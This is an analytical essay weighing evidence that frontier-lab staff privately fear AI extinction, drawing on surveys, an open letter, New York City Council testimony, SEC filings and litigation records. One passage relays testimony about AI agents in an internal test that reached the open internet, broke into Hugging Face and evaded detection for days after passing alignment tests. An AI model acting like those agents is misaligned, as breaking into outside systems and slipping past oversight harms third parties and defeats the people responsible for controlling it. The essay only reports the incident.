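Suppose 15% of the people invited reply to a survey, and half of those put the risk at 10% or more. They make up 7.5% of everyone invited. If nobody who ignored the invitation shares their view, the true share is 7.5%. If everybody who ignored it does, the true share is 7.5% plus the missing 85%, or 92.5%. Writing *r* for the response rate and *s* for the share of respondents who hold the view,

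*rs* ≤ true share ≤ *rs* + (1 − *r*)

The economist Charles Manski has long urged researchers to report bounds like these before making assumptions that narrow them. The range is always as wide as the share of people who didn't reply, so sending ten times as many invitations wouldn't narrow it unless a larger share replied. The margin of error that newspapers print covers only chance differences between samples, and it would look reassuringly small for a survey of 2,778 people.

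A more realistic worry than either extreme is that people who fear AI are somewhat more willing than others to answer questions about its future, just as worried colleagues may have been more willing to confide in Coxon. If they were twice as likely to reply, half the respondents would be worried when only a third of the surveyed population was. Grace and her colleagues tried to limit the problem by paying respondents and by saying little in the invitation about the questions. These steps make a large bias less likely but don't rule it out.

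The same arithmetic gives the response rate that a survey of a lab would need. If 70% of respondents at Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% or more, at least 72% of the research staff would need to have replied to prove that at least half of them hold that view. With a lower response rate, the conclusion would depend on an assumption about those who didn't reply.

### People already interested in the danger

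In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in the field, asked attendees about extinction and disempowerment and published the answers of 59 who agreed to share them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk.

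| Who answered | Number | Outcome they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI risk specialists, 2021 | 44 | The future is drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended | 30% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
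| Harvard audience, before the talk | 89 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% band |

The rows cover different outcomes, but most of the gap between the first row and the rest probably comes from who was asked. People who think extinction from AI is absurd are unlikely to make a career of preventing it, or to go to an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This matters for Coxon's claim because the best-known witnesses from the labs are safety researchers, who resemble the people in Bensinger's survey more than they resemble a typical engineer.

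Wording still affects answers within a single group. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. That attendee would have given a much lower answer if the organisers had asked only about extinction, which is what Coxon's phrase "kill us all" describes.

The Harvard study also shows how easily a p(doom) can change. Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions from Kestin and the audience for about 45 minutes. Afterwards the median answer had moved up to the 60–80% band, although the average rose by only about six percentage points. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and the others didn't change. Some of the newcomers may have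 felt they ought to agree with the speaker. An engineer who joins a lab where colleagues discuss extinction every week hears far more than an hour of such talk, and may feel the same pressure.

### Why an open question finds so little fear

Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers her team categorized were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, and respondents also mentioned misinformation, jobs and hype. The share who named existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. Karanam gives no response rate, so the bounds can't be calculated.

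She separates some worries that Coxon might well have grouped together. Another 4.0% of answers were about keeping AI under control or aligned with human values, 1.6% were about unspecified safety fears, and 1.0% were about people losing their agency or sense of meaning. One respondent in the safety category warned that human-level AI was approaching and "we are not ready". Even if all of these are counted with existential risk and no answer fits two categories, the total is only 10%.

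Karanam's title concludes "Our survey suggests not", which is a stronger claim than her question supports. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about fraud or propaganda, because these are already happening and the researcher reads about them daily. An open question shows what comes to mind first, rather than what people would say about a possibility if asked about it directly.

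Giving people a list of answers can greatly change what they say, even on an everyday subject. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare for life. About 62% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but fewer than 5% gave that answer when there was no list.

Both results can be accurate. In a group of 100 researchers, 40 might put extinction at 10% or more when asked for a number, while three name it as their greatest worry. Those three might be the ones most distressed by it. Some of the other 37 might have had no estimate before taking the survey, and others might have held a considered view for years without thinking about it much. Answers to the open question also don't distinguish these 37 from people who reject the idea outright, such as a respondent who wrote about armies and profit-hungry companies and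 added that rogue superintelligence was not a worry.

The direct question is the better test if by "earnestly" Coxon meant that colleagues would give a substantial probability when pressed, but the open question is better if he meant that fear of extinction occupies their minds. A survey at a lab could easily include both, with the open question first so that the direct one doesn't prompt the answer.

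A journalist could write opposite headlines from the same people's answers to agree-or-disagree questions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI researchers and professionals, and 111 (10%) replied. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Those percentages add up to 120, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two answers can both be reasonable, since a risk can deserve attention and still get too much of it.

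Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than the academics to call the risks overstated. This is very weak evidence about frontier labs, because the industry group was very small and anyone with a year's professional experience in machine learning could qualify for it. Every average Field reports for the group is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests it had just 14 people.

### Anthropic's poll of its own staff

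Anthropic polled its staff about the future a month before Coxon resigned. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared their answers with those of nearly 11,000 American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

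The poll ran from 9 to 12 August and drew 1,334 replies from all departments, according to Park's Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Its questions covered what AI will be able to do, how quickly firms will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs, but none dealt with catastrophe.

The summary gives no response rate, but LinkedIn listed about 5,567 Anthropic employees at the end of July. If that is roughly right, 24% of them replied. The Nobel result for all staff could then be anywhere from 22% to 98%, depending on how the rest would have answered. The poll alone therefore doesn't prove that most of Anthropic's staff expect extraordinary things from AI by 2030, though few people will doubt that they do. The published results also combine researchers with salespeople and recruiters,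 so they can't show what the people training the models think.

These expectations are relevant to Coxon's report because his deadline was the end of the decade. Few respondents seem to think AI will still be a modest office tool in 2030, a view that would give them little reason to fear extinction by then. But a person can expect Nobel-level AI by 2030 and look forward to it. Sacher and colleagues also put the answers into an economic model, and the median employee's answers implied 17.1% growth in American output in 2030. This figure doesn't show whether the typical employee is optimistic about survival, because the model translates beliefs about productivity into growth, and nobody had asked the staff how likely they thought a disaster was.

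The poll shows that Anthropic can question well over a thousand employees in four days, and that they will tell the company unwelcome things. Staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, an earlier staff survey about using AI at work, begins with the respondent's name, so it would have been a poor place to ask about extinction. Even so, some staff told Anthropic that they worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude's output.

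None of these surveys contains answers to the extinction question from a known population of frontier-lab staff. Bensinger put a similar question to some lab staff, but only to a few who already specialised in the risk. Anthropic surveyed a known population of lab staff, but asked about the economy.

### "Pacing the Frontier" as a headcount

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon's thread, employees of several frontier labs published the letter that Marks later linked to. thezvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories hope that AI could create a dramatically better future, but warn of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say society may therefore "need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country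 from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort" to build technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter doesn't mention extinction, give a probability, or call for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague". thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

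The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total was 1,224 when thezvi wrote the next day, Notebookcheck counted 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. About 86% of those 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day, which suggests that the organisers had collected most of the names privately beforehand. The total depends partly on whom the organisers managed to reach.

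Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, in a tally that thezvi quotes:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Google's percentage is unreliable because its signatories include people who work on cloud services and other products, and Google as a whole employs far more than 10,219 people. Anthropic's share is three times OpenAI's, as one would expect if Coxon was right about the two companies. But Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter and the company publicly supported it, which probably made signing feel natural there.

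OpenAI staff also risked little by signing. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, by the count of akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list. The letter was mild, and their employers were largely in favour of it. They might have been avoiding reporters or online abuse rather than their managers, but their reluctance suggests that fewer people would put their names to a stronger statement than agree with it.

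The 9.8% signing rate that Trask found at Anthropic doesn't show what share of staff fear extinction, because very different shares could produce it. Suppose 11% of the employees who put the risk at 10% or more signed, and 5% of the others did. That first group would then be 80% of the company. If 40% of the group signed and the rate among the others stayed at 5%, the group would be only 14% of the company.

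A signature doesn't reveal much about an individual's p(doom) either. An employee who puts extinction at 1% could sign because preparation seems prudent. Another who puts it at 60% might refuse because they find the letter too weak, much as Soares complained that it was "softpedaling". Many other non-signers presumably never saw the letter or don't sign letters.

The comments that 70 signatories left are more informative. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought the most likely outcomes were good. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that the labs must coordinate "to survive". As The Decoder said, the signatories don't agree with each other. thezvi nevertheless concludes that many lab employees are "terrified". Some plainly are, but we can't tell how many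 from a letter designed to attract people with different views of the risk.

Two comments are especially relevant to Coxon's report. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, as Coxon once did, wrote of feeling "quite afraid" of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that most industry leaders see "an uncomfortably high probability that things could go terribly wrong". This claim about what others believe is much like Coxon's, but it comes from an employee of a different company and was written before Coxon's thread, so it couldn't have been echoing it. However, Wolverton doesn't explain how he or she knew the leaders' views, and "terribly wrong" could mean many things besides extinction. Coxon and Hubinger also signed the letter, so adding its signatories to the colleagues who later backed Coxon would count some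 people twice.

An earlier one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, did mention extinction. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the hundreds who signed it in May 2023. Signing it meant agreeing that the risk is worth reducing, which someone could believe while putting the risk at 1%. Kestin and Soares note that 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence in a survey that July, so we can't use agreement with it to tell frightened lab staff from most voters.

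### The Gladstone estimates for 2024

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the US government, published a report on AI risk that the State Department had commissioned. The company's researchers had spoken to more than 200 people, including employees of the leading labs. According to CNN, they asked experts at frontier labs to privately share their estimates of the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%.

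This seems to give Coxon early support, since insiders gave alarming figures in private two and a half years before he reported it, but the range shows only the lowest and highest answers. CNN didn't report how many people answered or how Gladstone chose them, and five worried acquaintances could produce the same range as a hundred randomly chosen engineers. Gladstone itself warned that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

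The wording is also loose. An incident that *could* lead to irreversible effects needn't do so, and "global and irreversible" could describe something far short of extinction. For example, someone might reasonably have counted a leak of a lab's most dangerous model onto the internet, because nobody could have got it back.

2024 ended without a recognised AI catastrophe, but that is only weak evidence against a 4% or even a 20% risk, so it doesn't show that the insiders were wrong. If the risk was 20%, there was an 80% chance of getting through the year safely. A reader who began at even odds between a 20% risk and practically no risk should afterwards put about 44% on the 20% risk. Starting instead from even odds between a 4% risk and practically no risk, the reader should put about 49% on the 4% risk.

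Repeated estimates would be easier to test. If insiders had given a 20% chance every year for ten years, their own estimates would have implied only an 11% chance of nothing happening in that time. If nothing had happened, people could fairly stop believing them. At 4% a year, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of nothing happening. Even 4% a year comes to 34% over a decade, well above the 10% that Hubinger gave as his minimum, though the 34% is for a much vaguer outcome. Gladstone could have made its exercise far more useful by recording each person's estimate with a precise description of the event, then asking the same people again a year later.

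## What company records and sworn testimony can prove

Surveys and open letters capture what people say when asked about AI risk. Companies also produce many emails, board papers and chat messages for other purposes, and courts and legislatures sometimes make their staff answer questions under oath. Internal records and sworn testimony both leave less room for performance than an interview does. But lawyers draft or vet much of what companies write, and a witness under oath can still say "I don't know".

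### Timing and penalties

An email written before a dispute is valuable because its writer wasn't preparing for the dispute. If an Anthropic executive emailed a colleague in March 2026 that she was frightened of the next model, she can't have been answering Coxon, who resigned in September, though she may still have been trying to impress the colleague.

Witnesses who lie under oath can be punished for perjury. In New York, a witness commits perjury by intentionally swearing to something false that the witness doesn't believe. Honest mistakes are not perjury, so an oath is a better check on whether witnesses believe what they say about AI than on whether they are right.

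American evidence law separates belief from danger in much the same way. The federal rule against hearsay has an exception for statements about the speaker's own state of mind at the time. If a colleague told Coxon "I'm scared", a court could let him repeat the remark as evidence that the colleague was scared. The exception wouldn't let the court use the remark as evidence of danger, because it excludes statements of belief offered to prove the thing believed. It also wouldn't cover a colleague's remark that the chief scientist was scared, because that describes someone else's state of mind.

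### Who testified in New York

Coxon repeated his warning in testimony to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had called all 51 members together to consider a set of AI bills and had asked Coxon to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He testified voluntarily. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified remotely under subpoena.

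The companies were less willing to attend. Stan (2026) reports in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that Menin wrote to five of them in mid-September. Meta agreed to come. Google and Anthropic declined at first. They and OpenAI accepted only after Menin had authorised subpoenas, and Anthropic did so hours before it was due to receive one. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI didn't reply to the letter and didn't attend even after it received a subpoena.

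In a later announcement, the New York City Council called the evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI "sworn testimony". It is less clear whether the three former researchers took an oath. Kokotajlo and Turner were subpoenaed, but a subpoena compels a person to appear without putting them under oath. Anyone who wants to cite Coxon's words as sworn evidence should first check the video of the hearing.

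Coxon told the Council that, if nothing changed, people were "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this "could end in human extinction". This is stronger than anything in his September thread. He now expects loss of control, in the ordinary sense of the word, but still describes extinction only as possible. This was his own opinion of the danger, so it adds nothing to his report about his colleagues.

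Coxon's claims about his work are easier to check. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports him saying that by the end of his time at Anthropic he was in effect trying to automate himself. He added that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". Records could confirm or refute the claim about checking, because software teams normally log who reviewed each change and when.

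Kokotajlo said the labs' ability to notice misaligned AI was "already quite poor" and about to get much worse. His example was an internal OpenAI test in which AI agents reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He said the agents had earlier received reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he can't have witnessed the incident, and Gioino notes that Kokotajlo was drawing on OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's internal logs would be better evidence of this incident than his testimony.

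Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", which is also a personal estimate and refers to takeover, not extinction. He also testified that he had tried to change Google's contract with the Pentagon by sending 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind. According to Turner, Hassabis passed the proposals to two senior policy executives, and Google signed the contract before they had finished evaluating them. Turner had told the same story in an essay in July, before he received a subpoena. The story names the people involved and describes a document that should still be in several inboxes, so Google could easily disprove it if it were false. Coxon's claims about executives' private fears are much harder to check.

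### The request to quantify the worst case

Menin asked each company's representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered, "I don't know", and said it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026).

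BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* reports that Shane Cahill, Meta's director of AI policy and legislation, said he didn't have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models, and Google sent Alice Friend, a policy director. Stan reports that they couldn't put a number on the risk either. Graham told the Council that "getting this wrong has real consequences", which is also true of many other technologies.

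Menin's question was hard to answer well, so the refusals don't prove concealment. The question could mean "how likely is the worst case?" or "how bad would it be?" Benthall defines a risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. Menin didn't specify a hazard or a date. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to any numerical estimate of AI existential risk. On that view, "I don't know" is the most honest answer, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

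Gold's objection is a good reason not to treat a witness's number as a measurement of the danger, but a weaker reason for the witness to refuse to give one, because the Council would have learned something about what the witness believed even from a wild guess.

A representative's refusal to estimate the risk is almost no evidence of how high they privately think it is. Someone who put it at 20% would have declined to say so because the figure would have made headlines. Someone who put it at 0.1% might well have declined too, because even 0.1% of the world's population is eight million people. A company lawyer would presumably give both the same advice, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A refusal also doesn't show that nobody at the company has an estimate. Anthropic's witness offered none, although Amodei had given one on stage a year earlier and Hubinger had posted one the month before.

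Dwyer's answer is slightly more informative than the others. Dwyer mentioned figures up to 20% without calling any of them absurd, whereas someone who thought catastrophe was far-fetched could have said so and pleased many investors. This is weak evidence that OpenAI wasn't prepared to dismiss the risk under oath, and we can infer little from it about Dwyer's own estimate.

Dwyer also said that companies shouldn't train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. The Council could have asked whether OpenAI had written such a case for the model it was then training, who had signed it, and whether anyone had objected. A witness can't answer those questions with a remark about the limits of forecasting. The Council could also have asked Cahill for Meta's framework, since the words "in front of me" suggest that Meta has one somewhere else.

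Companies can also choose a witness who doesn't know the answers. When SpaceXAI finally appeared before the Council on 16 October, it sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government-affairs manager. The Council also heard from Devin Kim, who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot. He testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she was unaware of his dismissal and his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. That may well be true, but if so, the Council could learn almost nothing from her about whether his allegations were accurate.

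Under federal civil court rules, a party can list the subjects it wants to ask a company about, and the company must prepare its witness with what the organisation knows about them. The Council has had to keep asking. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs its technology committee, complained that AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" and said that follow-up letters were ready, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026).

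### What Anthropic told investors

When a company sells shares to the public, federal law requires it to file a registration statement that describes the business and the main risks of investing in it. Two days after Coxon resigned, Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, considered which risks Anthropic and OpenAI might have to list.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep the rest from misleading them. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care.

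This makes lawyers include almost everything, since leaving out a risk can be very expensive for the company and mentioning an unnecessary one only adds a paragraph. Microsoft told its shareholders in 2018 that AI algorithms may be flawed, and nobody took this as an admission of fear. Suppose 95% of AI companies whose directors feared a catastrophe would mention one in the filing, and 85% of those whose directors didn't would mention it too. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so finding the warning should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the directors fear a catastrophe.

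The passage about "political backlash" in Anthropic's October filing is even weaker evidence of fear. It describes a risk to shareholders from other people's reaction to Anthropic's views on safety, and Anthropic would face that risk whether or not those views were sincere.

An amendment of 10 November is more informative. In it, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI speeding up AI research, and that it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what current ones had done. The statement is specific, a false one could bring a lawsuit, and it concerns the process that Hubinger said worried him most. A company that privately thought self-improving AI was far-fetched would have had little reason to make it. But the statement is about the speed of AI research, so a director could sign it while expecting everything to turn out well.

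In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court set out a useful test for opinions like these. It held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts they would reasonably expect to hear about how it reached that opinion. The court imagined a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful. The company could keep quiet about one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had none, but not about having ignored its lawyers' advice.

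This makes the number and rank of a lab's worried staff legally relevant. Suppose a lab told investors it was confident that it could control its future models. One recruit's fears wouldn't make that statement misleading, but it might be misleading if most of the senior safety researchers had told the board the opposite. A shareholder lawsuit could therefore force a lab to reveal what Coxon described. Because nobody could sue after an extinction, the lawsuit would have to follow a fall in the share price that had some more ordinary cause.

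Sacks demanded a pause and an investigation in September, which would have come sooner, but Anthropic sold its shares in November and no federal agency is publicly known to have opened an investigation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share offerings, reviews filings like Anthropic's and often sends the company written questions. It usually waits at least 20 business days after clearing an offering to publish these letters and the replies, which in this case means until about mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The letters will show whether SEC staff asked about the resignation.

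### Emails and a diary from OpenAI's early years

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, has made public a lot of private writing by the lab's leaders. He first sued in 2024, arguing that the company had betrayed its founding as a charity. The released emails go back to 2015, long before the writers could have had this case in mind.

The records show that the fear was real, or at least that the founders expressed it in private. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk and Altman that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, artificial general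 intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can). They knew Musk feared that Hassabis would create such a dictatorship, and they worried that Musk's own terms would let Musk create one too.

The same men were at least as blunt in public. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and three months before his email, Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. At a conference that June, Altman joked that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. His emails and public remarks from that year show no sign that he was playing down the danger for the press.

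OpenAI's launch announcement, in December 2015, was milder. It said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and it didn't mention extinction. This somewhat supports Coxon's idea that the phrasing gets softer when a company speaks, though the founders had already given the more frightening version under their own names.

The emails do show a gap between public and private statements on other subjects. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Less than a month later, Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that as they got closer to building AI it would be "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Extracts from Brockman's diary became public in January 2026 and are mostly known for the entries about control and money, including one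 in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Musk's lawyers looked for diary passages about profit because they were trying to prove a broken promise about a charity. An entry about lying awake over extinction would not have helped their case, so the passages they chose don't show that Brockman cared about money and not about the danger. OpenAI complained that the lawyers had quoted the diary out of context, and it published more of the diary. Someone had a reason for presenting each court exhibit, just as colleagues who volunteer their views have a reason for doing so.

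The case also produced an example of the weakness of second-hand evidence. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's board accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He acknowledged that much of the material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of it with the people it concerned. Although the memo was confidential and a co-founder wrote it well before the lawsuit, parts of it were hearsay. A message in Anthropic's archive reading "everyone here is terrified" would have the same weakness.

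### Tobacco and oil

Internal records have settled arguments about what companies knew. On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies, including Thomas Sandefur of Brown and Williamson, told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were reporting on thousands of pages of Brown and Williamson papers that a paralegal, Merrell Williams, had secretly copied. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had written, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

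The papers showed that people at the top of the company had accepted that nicotine was addictive three decades before Sandefur's testimony, and that lawyers helped manage scientific research so that the company could keep the results confidential. Prosecutors investigated the executives for perjury but never charged them. The executives had testified about their beliefs, so a prosecutor would have had to prove that Sandefur himself thought nicotine was addictive, and someone else's 1963 memo couldn't prove that. Prosecutors would face the same difficulty with any AI executive who swore to a p(doom) of 1%.

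The Exxon records contain forecasts that can be checked against later temperatures. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) did this in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, using 16 temperature projections reported by the company's scientists between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as academic and government scientists projected. On a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming, the company's projections averaged 72%. The well-known forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

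In 2000, ExxonMobil was telling newspaper readers that gaps in knowledge kept scientists from making reliable predictions about the climate. The company has replied to criticism of such statements that its scientists published much of their work. That weakens the charge that it hid the research, but it doesn't change what its scientists had found.

A p(doom) is a judgment, not a finding in this sense. Exxon's scientists had calculated how much warming would follow from a given amount of carbon dioxide, and later temperature measurements showed they were about right. Brown and Williamson's parent company had paid for laboratory studies of nicotine. If a leaked memo showed that Anthropic's leaders privately put the chance of extinction at 30%, the public would learn that they were worried, and perhaps that they had been less than frank. The memo wouldn't establish that the risk was 30%, because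 an equally well-informed person could reject that estimate.

Labs do have measurements of how often models deceive people in tests, how fast research is speeding up and how long it takes to notice a model's escape. If a lab were concealing alarming results like these, the comparison with tobacco companies would be fair. Coxon said that executives were hiding how frightened they were, not that Anthropic was hiding such results.

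### Records that would test Coxon's report

The most direct record would be an internal poll. Anthropic surveyed more than 1,300 employees in August 2026, but none of the published questions was about catastrophe. A lab may have asked about it at another time, perhaps in a routine staff survey, and left the result in a slide deck. An old poll with names attached would have the problems of any employer-run survey, but nobody could have designed it to support or embarrass Coxon. A legislator could ask each lab whether it has such a poll.

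Message archives are the best source for testing the claim that executives soften their language in public. An investigator could collect every public statement about the risk that a lab's executives made in 2026, along with everything each of them wrote to colleagues about it in the two weeks before and after. Once someone had removed the names and any clue to the audience, readers who didn't know which passages were private would score how alarming each one was. The investigator would decide in advance how large a difference counts as "plainly stronger". They would also need to collect *every* relevant message, because a dozen frightening ones chosen from a million would prove very little.

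Archives may also be incomplete. Google let many employees' chats delete automatically after 24 hours while it was facing antitrust lawsuits, and two federal judges criticised it for failing to preserve them. Executives who expect lawyers to read their messages may voice their fears only in person. If the archive contained no private expressions of alarm, that would count against Coxon's claim, but less than it would at a company where people are less guarded in writing.

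Risk memos for a board may not show how worried their writers are. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, points out that Anthropic uses two vocabularies. In September Amodei warned of "catastrophic damage", and six days later the company announced outside evaluators in the language of testing and safeguards. Either terrified or merely thorough staff could write a board memo in that second vocabulary. Drafts would reveal more than the final version, especially if someone later removed a number or a blunt sentence. Companies can often withhold drafts that they sent to their lawyers for advice, as tobacco companies tried to do with their research.

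Outsiders can sometimes check a company's published claims against its internal evidence without a subpoena or a leak. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, got access to internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August Risk Report, which Hubinger relied on to reassure people about current models, had understated the acceleration.

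However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's account of the redacted material. METR was also studying the speed of research and had not been asked to find out what staff feared.

An evaluator with that kind of access could do so without seeing any trade secrets. It could ask the lab for past staff polls and any estimates of catastrophic risk given to the board, and it could compare public and private messages on the lab's premises. It would need to publish only a few figures, such as how many executives it had checked and how many had been plainly more alarmed in private. Those figures would reveal nothing about how to build a model, so protecting trade secrets would not be a valid reason to withhold them.

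## What whistleblower law and ethics say about disclosing such views

Until a lab lets an evaluator compare what its executives say in public and in private, outsiders will depend on employees who decide to talk. Journalists and politicians tend to call such people whistleblowers. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, called Coxon a whistleblower and quoted Menin saying that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard". But it isn't obvious that Coxon was a whistleblower, and American whistleblower laws would probably not have protected him if he had posted his thread and stayed in his job.

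### Whether Coxon fits the definition

Most researchers define whistleblowing as Janet Near and Marcia Miceli did in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). It happens when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people who may be able to do something about them.

Coxon easily meets the parts about membership and audience, since he had worked at both companies and was writing for a public that included legislators. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse relays a report that three senators were negotiating an AI safety bill prompted largely by Coxon's resignation.

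It is harder to say whether he disclosed a wrongful practice. He released no document and accused nobody of breaking the law. Racing towards self-improving AI is certainly a practice under the companies' control, and an immoral one if it is as reckless as he thinks. His report that colleagues fear extinction doesn't fit the definition by itself, because fear isn't a practice. The report matters mainly as evidence that the companies know what they are risking. His remark about executives who soften their language comes closer to fitting, because telling the public one thing and colleagues another could well be illegitimate.

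Calling Coxon a whistleblower makes him sound more credible, perhaps more than it should. The word brings to mind people like Merrell Williams, whose tobacco papers anyone could read without trusting him, but Coxon has no such papers. The word also suggests inside access and personal sacrifice, but readers who have already considered his four months at Anthropic and the shares he gave up would count those facts twice if they also gave him credit for the label. He also shouldn't lose credibility if a lawyer decides that the label doesn't apply.

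### One post under several laws

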